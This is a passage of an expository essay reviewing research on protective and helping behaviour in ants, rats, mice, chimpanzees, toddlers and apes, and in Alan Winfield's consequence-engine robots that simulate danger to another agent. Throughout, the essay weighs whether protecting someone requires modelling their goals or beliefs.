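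A simple trigger can produce a flexible response. Ants of the species in the 2009 experiment dig, carry and pull in an order that depends on what they have just done. A related species mostly digs around trapped adults but pulls at trapped pupae, whose softer bodies squeeze out more easily. Nowbahari and her colleagues never saw a rescuer pull an antenna, which is easily injured. An ant could avoid antennae without knowing what would hurt the captive. It only needs to tell antennae from legs, perhaps by smell, and pull the legs. In some other species, researchers have seen rescuers pull antennae too.

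### Calls for help

The chilled nestmates got no help, apparently because a trapped ant has to do something to attract rescuers. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?* (Miler and Turza, 2021) reviews these signals. Leaf-cutting ants buried by falling earth make a scraping vibration loud enough for people to hear, and their nestmates dig towards it. In another ant, *Solenopsis geminata*, nestmates dig mainly in response to the carbon dioxide that the buried ant gives off.

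The most informative case is *Megaponera analis*, an African ant that raids termite nests and carries its wounded home afterwards. Frank and colleagues, whose experiments Miler and Turza describe, silenced injured ants by painting over the organ that makes vibrations, and nestmates still picked them up. When the researchers smeared healthy ants with the contents of a gland in the head, the returning column carried them home too. Two sulphur compounds in the gland, dimethyl disulfide and dimethyl trisulfide, triggered this behaviour. A rescuer that assessed an ant's injuries should not have carried the healthy ants.

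The trigger for rescue differs between species. Workers of *Formica cinerea*, a sand-dwelling ant, did not rescue a dummy treated with the contents of the same gland, and they still rescued a captive whose jaws had been glued shut to block the gland. Individuals within a species also differ. Jaimes-Nino and her colleagues tied down a nestmate in front of *Cataglyphis nigra* workers and compared those that helped with those that came close and did nothing. Both groups moved at the same average speed, but the rescuers reached the captive about four minutes sooner and slowed down near it. Nine genes were more active in the rescuers in all the nervous tissues examined, and the researchers suggest that some of the differences may affect how well an ant detects alarm signals. This is still a hypothesis, because the study had only seven pooled samples of each kind of ant and did not test the effect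 of altering the genes.

Rescuers seem to choose whom to save without assessing the victim's prospects. In *Moribund Ants Do Not Call for Help*, Miler (2016) shortened the lives of some *Formica cinerea* workers by exposing them to carbon dioxide for an hour and a half. He then dropped treated and untreated ants one at a time into the pit of an antlion, a larva that seizes insects from the bottom of a funnel of sand, and placed a healthy nestmate nearby. The nestmate tried to rescue the victim in 34 of 90 tests with dying ants and 50 of 90 with untreated ones. Rescues of dying ants also started later and ended sooner. Rescuers attacked the antlion in 5 of the 34 rescues of dying ants and 19 of the 50 rescues of untreated ants.

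This pattern makes sense for the colony, which gains little by risking a healthy worker for one that will soon die. Miler attributes it to dying ants calling less, so a rescuer needs only to respond to the strength of the call. But the title of his paper overstates his evidence, because dying ants still got help in more than a third of the tests, and he inferred the weaker calling from the rescuers' behaviour without recording any signal. Carbon dioxide may also have left the victims too weak to call or struggle normally. In *Megaponera*, ants that have lost five legs ignore their nestmates and don't get carried home, which fits the idea that the victim's behaviour determines whether it is rescued.

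### What a rescuing ant can prove

Ants are a counterexample to the claim that protecting other agents requires a model of them only if their rescue attempts do protect nestmates, and many attempts fail. In Miler and Turza's review, ants of one species freed a nestmate from an antlion in 4 of 58 tests. *Formica cinerea* attempted a rescue in 28 of 48 tests and never saved the victim. In three of those attempts, the antlion released a dead ant and caught the rescuer. Weaver ants are much better at freeing nestmates wrapped in spider silk, and in one experiment every rescue they attempted succeeded.

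The evidence that rescue helps the injured is strongest for *Megaponera* ants. When Frank and colleagues made injured ants walk home alone, 32% died on the way, mostly caught by spiders, compared with 10% of healthy ants. Inside the nest, other workers lick the wounds. When the researchers prevented this, deaths among the injured rose from 10% to 80%. Carrying injured ants home and nursing them saves lives, and a chemical is enough to start the rescue. An agent can therefore protect another without predicting its movements, inferring its goals or attributing beliefs to it.

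Ant rescue doesn't show that an agent can protect another without information about it. Natural selection has presumably favoured colonies whose workers responded to the right chemical, and so matched the signal to the need for help. No worker has to represent that match, just as the gate in the corridor does not represent walking speed. The match breaks down in the case of the ants smeared with gland contents. An engineer who copied the ant's simple mechanism would still have to find a cue that goes with danger, and would not have millions of years to test it.

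The ant also gets much of its information from the victim, since a trapped or wounded worker gives off a signal and the rescuer responds to it. The man in the corridor gives no signal because he doesn't know he is in danger, so a protector that waited for one would let him fall. The ants are therefore a counterexample only for victims who signal their own trouble, in dangers old enough for a response to have evolved.

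### Rats and the trapped cagemate

Unlike an ant's digging, a rat's rescue can be recently learned. In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal, Jean Decety and Peggy Mason reported that rats learned to open a plastic tube with another rat trapped inside. According to *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* (Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues, 2024), the rats opened the tube with a likelihood of 77% when it held a rat and 10% when it was empty. Ben-Ami Bartal and her co-authors proposed that the free rat was moved by the other's distress. Before the release, they also recorded more ultrasonic calls of a kind that sometimes accompanies distress.

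In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) first trained one rat from each of 14 pairs to open a tube for food, so that the rats would not have to discover by accident how the door worked. When they then put each rat's cagemate inside, 12 of the 14 rats opened the door in the first trial. Across the experiment, the rats opened sooner and more often for a cagemate than for an empty tube, but later and less often than for food. They avoided the word "helping" because a rat might open the door to get company rather than to end its cagemate's distress.

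In 2011, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason tried to rule out the wish for company as the rats' motive. They arranged the tube so that the freed rat came out further away, and rats that already knew how to open the door kept opening it. But these rats had learned to open it when doing so led to contact, and they may have continued out of habit. Nugroho and colleagues cite two later studies in which inexperienced rats could only release the other rat into a more distant chamber. Those rats did not keep opening the door.

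In an experiment that Miler and Turza describe, other researchers put one rat in a pool of water instead of a tube, and a second rat could slide open a door to let it reach dry ground. Rats often opened the door, and they did so faster if they had been in the pool themselves. This suggests that a rat's own experience of a danger helps it respond when another rat faces it, as simulation theorists would expect. Schwartz and colleagues challenged the result with further experiments and again argued that the pursuit of company explained it better. Hachiga and colleagues then let rats choose, in an E-shaped maze, between a chamber with a restrained cagemate and one with an unrestrained cagemate. The rats showed no preference, although a rat motivated by distress should have gone to the restrained one.

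A drug experiment seemed to support the role of distress. In *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues (2016) tested five groups of 16 pairs of rats for an hour a day over 12 days. Depending on the group, the free rats received midazolam, which reduces anxiety, nadolol, which blocks some of the bodily effects of stress but does not enter the brain, salt water or no injection. Rats on midazolam opened the tube for a cagemate less than rats that had salt water or no injection, while nadolol made no difference. In separate groups of eight, rats on midazolam readily opened a tube containing chocolate, so the drug had not simply made them too drowsy or slow to learn.

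The chocolate test shows that a drugged rat can open the door and will do so for food, but not that it still wants company as much as before. If midazolam reduced the rat's desire for company, the results would look the same. Ben-Ami Bartal and her colleagues note that drugs of this type can reduce the activity of oxytocin, a hormone involved in social behaviour, but they also cite evidence that such drugs make rats more ready to approach others. A further test would be whether drugged rats open a door to a companion that is not trapped.

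The same researchers measured a stress hormone in 20 free rats that had watched a trapped cagemate for 40 minutes with the door taped shut. In the following days, the rats with the largest hormone response helped least, and those with the smallest helped most consistently and fastest. Even if distress drives helping, too much distress seems to prevent it. An observation by Kalamari and colleagues, quoted by Nugroho and colleagues, also suggests this. When the trapped rat was in a cylinder too narrow for it to turn, it struggled and soiled itself, and the free rats kept away and did not press the lever that would have released it. This is a problem for the idea that a rat's empathy makes it a protector, because the victims in most obvious need got no help.

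Nugroho and colleagues question whether rats find the usual tube unpleasant. They locked eight rats in the model of tube used in 2011 for about 18 minutes a day over four or five days, while eight others explored an open tube. On the final day, all the rats could enter and leave the tube freely. The rats that had been locked in spent 18% of the session inside, and the others spent 38%. Both figures are above the 7% or so expected if the rats had moved at random. In an earlier study by Hachiga and colleagues, rats learned to press a lever to get back into a tube that had confined them. Rats burrow, so they may like tunnels.

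Opening the tube is protective only if the trapped rat is in distress, and the evidence doesn't rule that out. A rat that enters an open tube hasn't chosen to be locked in it. Rats with a history of confinement spent about half as much time inside as the others, and with only eight rats per group, this difference may be real even though it isn't statistically significant. In a related experiment with 16 hamsters, those that had been confined appeared inside the tube in an average of 8 of 120 photographs, compared with 44 for those never confined. Nugroho and colleagues suggest that the confined hamsters were bored with the tube. The drug experiment provides evidence of distress, since 30 of its 80 trapped rats opened the door from the inside, though curiosity could also explain this.

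The dispute is about motives, and neither explanation requires the free rat to have a rich model of its companion. A cue and a learned response are enough, because a rat that becomes distressed when its companion is distressed can learn which action ends the feeling, and a rat that wants company can learn which action brings company. None of these experiments varied what the captive was trying to do while keeping its distress and its value as company the same, which is needed to test whether rats infer that the captive wants to get out.

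### Mice and unconscious companions

A rat that frees a trapped companion is rewarded with a possible playmate, but an unconscious mouse offers its rescuer no such reward. In *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) put mice together with anaesthetised cagemates. The mice sniffed and groomed their cagemates and licked their eyes, but most often they gripped the unconscious animal's tongue with their teeth and repeatedly pulled it out of the mouth. The ten anaesthetised mice that had a bystander regained the ability to right themselves sooner than the nine that lay alone.

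Cao and colleagues also found out why tongue-pulling works. When they pinched anaesthetised mice on the tongue, a hind paw or the back, only the tongue pinch brought the animals round sooner. Nerve cells that serve the tongue connect to a part of the brainstem that promotes wakefulness, and blocking this pathway abolished the benefit. The effect on the unconscious mouse is therefore well established, but it doesn't show what the other mouse is trying to do, because a mouse could pull another's tongue without knowing that this helps to wake it.

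A second research group reported similar behaviour in *Science* the same year, and Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, argues that posture could explain it. The unconscious and dead mice in that study lay on their backs and received the treatment, while the supposedly sleeping mice lay on their bellies, as sleeping mice normally do, and received little of it. Mice rarely lie on their backs when resting or meeting others. Arakawa suggests that the odd position exposes the mouth and invites grooming, which leads other mice to pull at the tongue and remove anything lodged there. He adds that if this behaviour shows a wish to rescue, then cannibalism, which also occurs in mice, would have to show a wish to murder. The comparison is a fair warning against reading human motives into mice, although it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

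Cao's experiments fit the posture theory less well, because the bystander mice ignored dead mice. If the dead mice also lay on their backs, posture cannot be the only trigger. A mouse might respond to an animal that is on its back and also warm or breathing, which would still be a response to cues. Testing unconscious and dead mice in both positions would settle how much posture matters. It is also unclear whether tongue-pulling counts as protection. Wild mice do not meet anaesthetised companions, and nobody has shown that the habit evolved because it revives others rather than because grooming keeps them clean.

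### Chimpanzees that warn companions

When a chimpanzee sees a snake, its companions may not call for help because they haven't noticed the danger. If the chimpanzee warns only the companions that are unaware of the snake, it might be using information about what others know. Biologists have tested this by placing model snakes on the paths of wild apes.

*The motivation to inform others* (Taylor, Adue and colleagues, 2024) summarises experiments on how chimpanzees and bonobos respond to snakes. In one experiment, chimpanzees that found a model viper or similar dangerous snake behaved as if they meant to warn group members who were unaware of it. A later study found the same pattern in bonobos and in another chimpanzee population. Chimpanzees were more likely to call if they had not yet heard another's alarm, and some stopped once their companions were safely away. But in an experiment with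 a moving snake, chimpanzees called no more in company than alone, and their calling depended largely on whether close social partners were present rather than on whether anyone was in danger.

Even the positive results have a simpler explanation. An experienced chimpanzee may have seen others walk towards snakes and get bitten, and so learned to call when a companion moves towards one. Uninformed companions are the most likely to walk towards a hidden snake, so this chimpanzee would seem to respond to their ignorance while responding only to their movement. In terms of the five levels, it would have a dynamics model of its companions but no information about what they know.

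Taylor and colleagues tried to rule out such learning by using a danger that none of the chimpanzees could have met in the wild. They showed a large mechanical spider to nine adult males in the Budongo Forest in Uganda, from about seven metres away. Each male was alone the first time he saw it. The second time, four were alone again and five had at least one other chimpanzee nearby. If calls are mainly outbursts of surprise, all the males should have reacted less the second time.

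The number of males that called fell from three of four to one of four among those tested alone, and rose from two of five to three of five among those in company. The difference is in the direction the researchers predicted but is far from statistically significant. In the 30 seconds after they noticed the spider, the males in company looked at it for 18.8 seconds on average, compared with 9.8 for those alone. That difference was significant, though only narrowly in one of the tests (p = 0.046, uncorrected for the two comparisons). Chimpanzees follow one another's gaze, so a long stare could direct a companion's attention to the spider, but it could also mean that a chimpanzee feels safe enough to linger when it has company.

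The males were also not assigned to groups at random. Those that were often alone were tested alone, and they may differ from more sociable males in how they react to danger. The most important limitation, which Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, is that none of the companions had seen the spider before. The experiment therefore compares males with uninformed companions to males alone, and cannot separate an effect of the companions' knowledge from an effect of their presence.

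Researchers could separate the two by showing the spider to some of the companions beforehand. If the males called more to companions who had not seen it, they would be using some information about others' knowledge. But they could do this just by tracking who has looked in the right direction, without understanding false beliefs. Experiments with captive apes test that understanding more directly, because the apes help a person who is mistaken about where something is.

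## Helping experiments with children, apes and adults

Psychologists first designed the captive apes' task for toddlers, who begin to help other people soon after their first birthday. Most experiments with toddlers test instrumental helping, such as handing someone a pencil that is out of reach. This helps the person with a task rather than protecting them from harm. But an experimenter can change what an adult wants or believes while keeping the rest of the scene almost the same, which is hard to do with a trapped ant or a wild chimpanzee.

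### Why toddlers help

In 2006 Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello put 18-month-old children in ten situations where an adult failed to do something. For example, he dropped a clothespin and could not reach it, or bumped into the closed doors of a cabinet with his arms full. Each situation had a control version, such as one where he threw the clothespin down on purpose and did not reach for it. In six of the ten situations, children did the helpful thing more often when the adult needed help than in the control version. Young chimpanzees helped too, though less often and in fewer kinds of situation.

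One explanation is that the child cares about the adult and wants the adult to benefit. Later experiments by Warneken, Tomasello and their colleagues partly support this. Rewards did not make toddlers help more, and children who had received a reward for helping helped less afterwards. 18-month-olds also still helped when they had to get past an obstacle first. But Svetlova and colleagues found that 18-month-olds rarely helped when they had to give up a favourite object from home, although 30-month-olds were more willing. Dahl also found that parents often encourage and praise helping at home, so a child may expect approval even if nobody offers a reward in the laboratory.

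In two rival explanations, the child takes up the adult's goal without caring about the adult. The first is goal contagion, in which watching someone pursue a goal primes the observer to pursue it too. For example, adults who read about a character trying to earn money then work harder to earn money themselves. If this were why toddlers help, a toddler who saw an adult reach for a pencil should want the pencil for itself, but toddlers usually hand it over.

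The second explanation, goal slippage, avoids this problem. The child represents the goal as an outcome, "the pencil is in her hand", without representing it as someone else's goal. Thinking of the outcome prompts actions that would bring it about, so the child finishes the adult's task as if it were the child's own. This still requires goal inference, but the child doesn't have to represent the adult's desires.

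If goal slippage explains helping, a child should keep helping after the adult has lost interest in the goal, whereas a child who helps out of concern should stop. The two explanations also differ when the goal is harmful, as when an adult reaches for a pan without knowing that it is hot. A child who had simply taken over her goal would push the pan towards her, but a child who cared about her and knew the pan was hot would have a reason to push it away. Goal slippage also has difficulty explaining protection, because a protector often has to imagine an accident to prevent it. If imagining an outcome prompted people to bring it about, something would have to suppress that impulse.

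Hepach and colleagues measured two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with arousal, while an adult tried and failed to reach a crayon she had dropped. The children's arousal rose, then fell just as much when someone else gave her the crayon as when they did. This suggests that they did not help mainly for the fun of joining in. But the result does not separate concern from goal slippage, because the adult gets the crayon whoever hands it to her.

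### From a goal to the right action

A child can recognise what someone wants and still not use that to help them. Hobbs and Spelke (2015), in *Goal attributions and instrumental helping at 14 and 24 months of age*, first showed 18 toddlers aged 14 months an adult who repeatedly reached for one of two objects, such as a ball and a teddy bear. The objects then swapped places. The toddlers looked longer when the adult reached for the other object than when she reached for the same object in its new place, so they had registered which object she wanted.

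In the next experiment, the adult again showed which object she wanted, but then both objects moved to where she could neither see nor reach them. She held out her hand and asked, "can you help me?" Another group of 14-month-olds gave her something in 72% of trials, so most of them understood that she wanted an object and were willing to give her one. But they gave her the object she had reached for in an average of 1.28 of the four trials, and the other object in 1.61. A further group saw more of her earlier reaches but still did not reliably prefer the right object. Two-year-olds gave her the right object nearly twice as often as the wrong one, though not reliably on their first attempt.

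The 14-month-olds did better when the adult could see the objects and reached towards the one she wanted as she asked for help. It then made no difference whether she had previously reached for the same object or the other one. At this age, toddlers seem to base their help on what a person is doing now rather than on what they remember about her. Like the trapped ant, the adult provides the information her helper needs when she needs help.

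A helper who knows the goal may not know how to achieve it. Bridgers and Gweon (2018), in *Means-Inference as a Source of Variability in Early Helping*, use the distinction between inferring a goal and inferring the means to explain why Warneken and Tomasello's toddlers failed to help in some situations. When the adult could not sit down because there was a bottle on his chair, his goal was obvious, but children rarely moved the bottle. They had never had a chance to clear the chair, whereas they had practised opening the cabinet doors and did help with those. Bridgers and Gweon acknowledge that the comparison is speculative because the situations also differed in other ways.

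Bridgers and colleagues kept the goal constant and varied the cause of the problem. Children aged two and three learned that a yellow button on a toy played music, that a red one did nothing, and that one of three such toys was broken. An adult who did not know this then pressed a button, got no music and asked for help. If she had pressed the yellow button, her toy had to be the broken one, and children brought her another. If she had pressed the red button, they turned her toy over and showed her the yellow button. Since her goal was the same in both cases, the children must have used what they knew about the toys to choose how to help.

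Protectors also need this kind of knowledge. Someone who sees a child choking knows that the child wants to breathe, but must also know how to clear a blocked airway. A model of the child, however detailed, cannot provide that knowledge.

Children sometimes refuse a request in order to serve the goal behind it. In an experiment by Martin and Olson, described by Bridgers and Gweon, an adult asked for a cup that had a crack in it, and children gave her an intact one. The children needed to know only what she wanted the cup for, not what might harm her, because a cracked cup would defeat her own purpose. Their response therefore need not be an early form of overruling people for their own good, though it looks like one.

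### The two-box task

In the tasks described so far, helpers do not need to know what the other person believes. In *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm*, Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009) designed a task in which the right way to help depends on the other person's false belief. Children do not have to answer a question about where someone will look, as they do in the spoken tests they usually pass only at four or five.

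A man looks into two empty boxes and leaves the room. An assistant teaches a child to lock and unlock the boxes with a wooden pin. The man comes back with a toy caterpillar, plays with it and puts it in one of the boxes. In the false-belief condition, he then goes out to get his keys, and the assistant moves the toy to the other box as a trick on him. In the true-belief condition, he stays and watches her move it. He never sees her lock the boxes.

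In both conditions, the man then pulls at the lid of the box where he first put the toy. He fails to open it and sits down between the boxes, looking puzzled. How the child should help depends on where he thinks the toy is. If he saw it being moved, he presumably wants this box open for some other reason, and the child should open it. If he didn't, he presumably wants his toy, and the child should fetch it from the other box.

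In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) adapted the task for 34 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans at Leipzig Zoo. They later retested 29 of these apes with a different comparison, in which the man had no idea where the object was. The effect sizes below run from 0 (no difference between conditions) to 1. The children's are phi coefficients calculated from the published test statistics, and the apes' are the published r values.

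| Group | Chose the box with the object when the man had a false belief | Chose it in the comparison condition | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged two and a half | 83% | 25% (true belief) | 0.59 |
| Children aged 18 months | 72% | 16% (true belief) | 0.56 |
| Children aged 16 months | 80% | 44% (true belief) | 0.37 |
| Apes, first study | 76.5% | 53.1% (true belief) | 0.42 |
| Apes, second study | 72.0% | 50.1% (no belief about the place) | 0.41 |

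The evidence comes from the difference between the false-belief and true-belief conditions, because a child who always went for the toy would get a perfect score in the false-belief tests. In those tests, the 16-month-olds went for the toy slightly more often than the 18-month-olds, but they also went for it in nearly half of the true-belief tests. The apes did much the same, choosing at random when the man had seen the object move. Buttelmann and colleagues suggest that apes may find it hard to understand why anyone would want to open an empty box.

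The second study with apes was meant to exclude a simpler rule, that someone who doesn't know where his object is must be looking for it. Apes following this rule should have fetched the object as often for a man who had no belief about where it was as for a man with a false belief, but they chose at random when the man had no belief. However, the two conditions also differed in what the man paid attention to. Before leaving, he told the apes twice that the object was in the box in the false-belief condition, but twice that the box was made of wood in the other. Apes that noticed only whether he was interested in the object or the box would have produced the same results.

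The apes' motives are also unclear. During training they received a grape for unlocking a box, and in the tests they received one whichever box they chose. This was a sensible way to prevent them from learning the right answer from the rewards. But it means the experiment shows how apes choose between two ways of helping, but not whether they would help without a grape.

### Beliefs or the situation

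Priewasser, Rafetseder and colleagues (2018) repeated the children's version of the task with 28 children aged 20 to 32 months and found the same difference between conditions (*Helping as an early indicator of a theory of mind*). But while running it, they noticed that the two conditions felt quite different. In the false-belief condition, the adult leaves in the middle of playing with her toy, so it is natural to expect her to come back for it, and the assistant moves it while she is away. In the true-belief condition, she watches someone else handle the toy, as if it were not hers or she had lost interest in it.

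A child could therefore infer what the adult wants from the earlier events, without thinking about her beliefs. The teleological account would explain the result this way. A child reasoning purely from the facts would think that the adult will be happier with her toy and that the toy is in the other box, so somebody should get it out.

To separate the two explanations, Priewasser and colleagues tested 54 children with an added third box that had never held the toy. In the critical condition, the adult left the room, the assistant moved the toy from the first box to the second, and the adult came back and tried to open the third. She had no reason to think her toy was there. If the children worked out her goal from her beliefs, they should have concluded that she wanted the third box open for some other reason, and opened it. The teleological explanation predicts that they would think she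 still wanted her toy and go to the second box, which is where they went.

A child who understood false beliefs might do this too, for example if they thought the adult had forgotten which box she had used. But if children fetch the toy whichever empty box the adult tries, fetching it in the original task still does not show that they knew what she believed.

Allen (2015) raised a related objection in *How to Help*, arguing that children aged three to five respond to a trick being played. In one condition, the adult returned and tried to open the box that now held the toy, although she believed it was empty. Allen reasoned that children who considered her belief would conclude that she wanted an empty box and would direct her to the other one. Instead, the children opened the box with the toy. In another condition, the adult wanted somewhere to put more toys and tried to open a box she didn't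 know was full. Three-year-olds opened the full box, four-year-olds chose at random, and five-year-olds opened the empty one.

In *Calling for Careful Designs for the Evaluation of Interactive Behavioral Measures*, Buttelmann (2017) replied that these conditions were harder than his own. When the adult pulled at the box with the toy in it, her action and the toy both drew children to the same place. Her behaviour also didn't fit her belief, which might have puzzled them. In the condition with the extra toys, children had to work out which box she wanted to avoid, and they pass spoken tests of that kind at a later age than the usual ones. He also cited two studies in which 18-month-olds passed similar tasks that involved no trick.

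The reply shows that children can succeed without a trick, and that Allen's results with older children are weak evidence about toddlers. But it was a reply to Allen, and the third-box experiment avoids several of the problems Buttelmann identified, because it used children about as old as those in the original study and the adult always pulled at an empty box. Buttelmann proposed running two versions of the task that differ only in whether there is a trick. That would be worth doing, but it wouldn't remove the difference in how interested the adult seems to be in her toy.

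Attempts to repeat the findings have had mixed results. A conceptual replication of the two-box task tested 41 infants aged 18 months in the false-belief condition and then a larger sample of 97, with 33 more in the true-belief condition. Neither experiment reproduced the original result. Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Actions do not speak louder than words*, consider the two-box findings at least partly replicable, but had less success with a related task. In that task, an adult puts two unfamiliar objects in separate boxes and leaves, and somebody swaps the objects. She comes back, points to one box and asks for the "sefo" inside. If she did not see the swap, she must mean the object that is now in the other box.

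In the original version of that experiment, 17-month-olds mostly brought the object the adult had in mind. Wenzel and colleagues repeated it in two laboratories with 48 children of the same age and 48 three-year-olds, and tried modified versions with two-year-olds. They found no evidence that any group except adults took the requester's false belief into account. This skill would matter in an emergency, such as when a man asks for water and points to a bottle that someone has refilled with bleach, because a helper who hands him that bottle will poison him. But the same children's results on spoken tests suggested that the task may underestimate what they understand, so failing it does not show that they would be poor protectors.

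Poulin-Dubois, Burnside and colleagues (2018) reviewed the wider dispute in *Do infants understand false beliefs?* and concluded that it remains an open question whether infants have a rich theory of mind. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2023) argue that children acquire this ability in steps, so a toddler might be able to take account of what somebody has seen without yet fully understanding that a belief can be wrong.

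The dispute matters less for protection than it may seem. A child who reasons teleologically and saw the man in the corridor would know that the door was open and that he would be safer away from it. The child could shout "Stop!" without considering what he believed, but would also shout at people who had seen the door. Warning only people who had not seen the door would be better evidence that a protector uses information about beliefs.

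### Warnings before the mistake

Some children in the two-box experiments spoke up or pointed while the man was making his mistake. Among the two-and-a-half-year-olds, seven of the 12 in the false-belief condition tried to tell him where the toy was, some before he had touched the box, compared with one of the 12 in the true-belief condition. Among the younger children, ten of the 50 in the false-belief condition told him, mostly by pointing, compared with four of the 50 in the true-belief condition. One girl told him as soon as he came through the door. When he still pulled at the empty box, she opened it for him, as if he now knew where the toy was and wanted something else. Buttelmann and colleagues left her out of the analysis because, by telling him, she had in effect moved herself into the true-belief condition.

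These children saved the man some trouble but did not protect him from harm. Birgit Knudsen and Ulf Liszkowski studied something closer to protection in *18-month-olds predict specific action mistakes* (2012). While an adult was away, they removed her toy and left material she wanted to avoid in both places where the toy might have been. Infants warned her mainly about the material in one place when she wrongly believed the toy was still there, and about both equally when she had no idea which place held the toy.

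To do this, an infant had to know what counts as harm to another person, in this case that she found the material unpleasant. The infant also had to act before the other person reached for anything or showed distress. Neither the ants nor Hobbs and Spelke's 14-month-olds helped under such conditions.

It is less certain that the infants attributed a false belief to her. They might have expected her to go back to wherever she had last seen her toy. Infants using this rule would know which place to warn her about when she had a false belief, but not when she had no idea where the toy was. Buttelmann and colleagues raise the same possibility about an experiment in which apes looked towards the place where a mistaken person was about to search. Such an infant could give a timely warning using only a memory of what the adult had seen and a prediction of where she would go, which is a little more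 than a dynamics model but less than a theory of mind.

Liszkowski, along with Poulin-Dubois and other researchers, later judged the question of infants' theory of mind to be open. He also took part in the failed replication of the "sefo" task. The warning experiment is the closest of these studies to real protection, so it is worth replicating directly with a larger sample.

Warneken (2013) found that two-year-olds were just as likely to help an adult who had not noticed an accident, such as something falling off a table, as one who had. A child who helps an adult who hasn't noticed is not responding to a request, a reaching hand or a look of distress. Hepach and colleagues similarly found that 18-month-olds helped just as much when the adult was not there to see it.

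The child could produce either result without thinking about the adult's ignorance. It may be enough to see that something has fallen from where it belongs and to want it back there. The results show that helpers can start without a signal from the person they help, provided that the problem is visible. A child can see a fallen object but would have to predict a fall down the stairs.

### Whether better understanding brings more help

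If protecting people depends on understanding them, those who understand others better might help more. *Theory of Mind and Prosocial Behavior in Childhood* (Imuta, Henry and colleagues, 2016) combined 76 studies of 6,432 children aged two to twelve. The correlation between children's scores on theory-of-mind tests and their helping, sharing and similar behaviour was 0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation in that behaviour between children. If both scores followed a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 children in the top half on theory of mind would also be in the more helpful half, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

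The correlation does not show that theory of mind makes children more helpful. Helping may give children practice in understanding others, or conversations at home may develop both. Older children also tend to do better on both, so comparisons have to control for age.

A weak correlation doesn't show that understanding is unnecessary, either. Suppose that a child must recognise a goal before helping someone reach it, and that every child in a study can do this. Differences in how well they understand more complicated beliefs might then have no effect on how often they help, even though none of them could help without recognising the goal. To test necessity, researchers would need children who lacked the relevant understanding, and a task that required it. Few of the tasks in such studies involve someone in danger, so the correlation is also little evidence about protection in particular.

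Many autistic children pass false-belief tests later than other children, so the ability to help might be separable in them from the ability to understand beliefs. *Helping and Cooperation in Children with Autism* (Liebal, Colombi and colleagues, 2008) compared autistic children with children who had other developmental delays. Both groups helped an adult who was having trouble with a task. In a second study, fewer of the autistic children succeeded at tasks that required working with an adult, and they made fewer attempts to bring her back when she stopped. The first study shows that difficulty with some kinds of social understanding need not reduce the willingness to help. It does not show that the autistic children helped without the understanding the task required, because helping someone with a visible problem requires knowing her goal but not her beliefs.

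In psychopathy, a personality disorder marked by callousness and disregard for other people's welfare, the ability to understand other minds can be intact. Blair, Sellars and colleagues (1996), in *Theory of Mind in the Psychopath*, gave 25 prisoners with psychopathy and 25 without it stories about lies, bluffs and misunderstandings. The two groups explained the characters' mental states equally well. This is evidence that having a model of another person is not sufficient for protecting them, although the prisoners had no opportunity to rescue anyone.

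Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018), in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, tested prisoners on a task in which another person's view of a scene usually interferes with a participant's own judgment, even when that view is irrelevant. The interference was weaker in prisoners with more psychopathic traits, though they could still take the other person's perspective when the task required it. A protector who considers other people's perspectives only when instructed to may miss a danger that nobody has pointed out. People with psychopathy might therefore sometimes fail to help because they don't use their ability to take another person's perspective, as well as because they don't care about the result.

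## Robots and simulated agents that predict danger to another

Engineers build the part of a robot that predicts other agents, so they can remove it and test whether the robot still helps, which psychologists cannot do with a toddler. Engineers also know exactly what information the robot has about the agent it is protecting. Much of the work on such robots comes from Alan Winfield's group at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. The group gave robots what Winfield calls a consequence engine, an internal simulator for trying out actions before carrying one out.

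### The consequence engine

The engine runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which can drive the robot without it. At the start of each cycle, the engine copies the current positions and headings of the robot and nearby agents into the simulator. It then simulates the robot taking one candidate action, such as moving to a particular point, while the other agents carry on as before. It scores the result for the robot and for the others, then tests the next action. Once the engine has scored every candidate action, the controller uses the scores to choose an action. The engine then discards the results and starts the next cycle from updated positions.

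In *From robot swarms to ethical robots* (Winfield, 2015), the simulator runs about 600 times faster than real time and the engine completes two cycles a second, so each cycle can simulate 300 seconds of events. If the robot looks 10 seconds ahead, it can test about 30 actions. The small robots in Winfield's experiments travel about 70 centimetres in 10 seconds. Looking further ahead would leave time to test fewer actions. In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) also point out that a robot with no limit on its foresight would find that every action eventually leads to danger, and would be unable to move.

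Winfield illustrates the scoring with a person walking towards a hole in the ground. A nearby robot has four possible actions, and each outcome has a score from 0 (completely safe) to 10 (very dangerous).

| Robot's action | Score for the robot | Score for the person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and to the left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
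| Ahead and to the right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

If the person would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action with the lowest danger score for the person. Here that means driving into the person, whereas a robot with a simple ban on collisions would stand still and let them fall.

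If the person's scores differ between actions, the robot's own scores don't affect its choice. Had the collision scored 6 for each of them, the robot would still have collided, even though the total harm would have been 12, compared with 10 for standing still.

The designers chose these scores, which are the robot's only information about harm. For a person with brittle bones, the collision might also deserve a 10. All four scores for the person would then be equal, so the robot would follow the first part of the rule and protect itself.

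### Rescue trials with wheeled robots

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an ethical robot*, tested the rule on small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One robot had the consequence engine, and another stood in for the person. The experimenters marked an area of the floor as the hole and gave its position to the first robot. The stand-in could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it. Winfield describes the runs in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014). The first robot set off for its own destination, turned aside to intercept the stand-in, and then continued. It kept the stand-in out of the hole in every run.

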